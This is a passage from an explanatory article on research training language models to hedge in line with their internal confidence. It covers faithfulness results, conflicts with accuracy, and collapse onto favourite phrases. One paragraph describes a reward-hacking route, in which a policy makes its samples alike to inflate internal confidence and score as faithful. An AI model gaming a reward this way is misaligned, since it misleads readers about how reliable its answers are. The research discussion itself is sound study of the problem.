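Both trained models were more faithful than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61), even though the larger models were prompted to hedge faithfully. Converting numerical confidence into words barely reduced faithfulness, which is the best evidence so far that hedges can closely track internal confidence across different tasks.

The paper's headline claim is that RLMF improves on ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That figure comes from Qwen3 8B, which ordinary training left slightly less faithful than before. For Llama the improvement was about 9%, and the Brier score was worse than after training without the bonus. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness and calibration against the truth can conflict.

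Faithfulness can conflict with accuracy because the method measures internal confidence by how much a model's samples agree. If a model gives "Nouadhibou" as the capital of Mauritania in all ten samples, its internal confidence is 1.0, and stating this wrong answer without hedging is faithful. Only the accuracy and calibration terms penalize that. In principle, a policy could also become faithful by making its samples more alike, which would raise its internal confidence to match a high stated score. Preference training already has this effect on samples. Liu and colleagues found that their method worked about equally well at all levels of internal confidence, which suggests that their models didn't take this shortcut entirely. Blanket hedging is less of a danger under this reward, because a low stated score on a sentence that every sample supports counts as unfaithful.

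### Favourite phrases

Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the hedges out of reinforcement learning because they expected a policy trained on wording to settle on a few phrases, and the usual faithfulness measures don't penalise repetition.

The amplification formula supports the worry. Suppose a policy uses five phrases for 60% confidence equally often, and a judge scores "I believe" 0.1 higher than the other four. The best policy then uses "I believe" 65% of the time at β = 0.05 and 97% of the time at β = 0.02. A measure of calibration would show no change, because all five phrases mean the same thing. But a reader who sees "I believe" in every other sentence will probably stop noticing it, much as people learn to skip a stock disclaimer.

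Supervised training on hedged examples can also make a model's wording repetitive. Liu and colleagues compared their rewritten answers with those of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which fine-tunes a model on hedged sentence templates. The template-trained model's longer answers repeated the same phrases and sentence structures, and human annotators preferred the rewritten answers at least 95% of the time for diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context.

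Using a second model to write the hedges means running another model on every answer, and that model could change more than the hedge. The policy still writes plain sentences with numbers attached, so its own wording hasn't changed. If a developer later ran ordinary preference training on the rewritten text, a reward model that gives "I'm not sure" low scores would penalise the new hedges just like the old ones.
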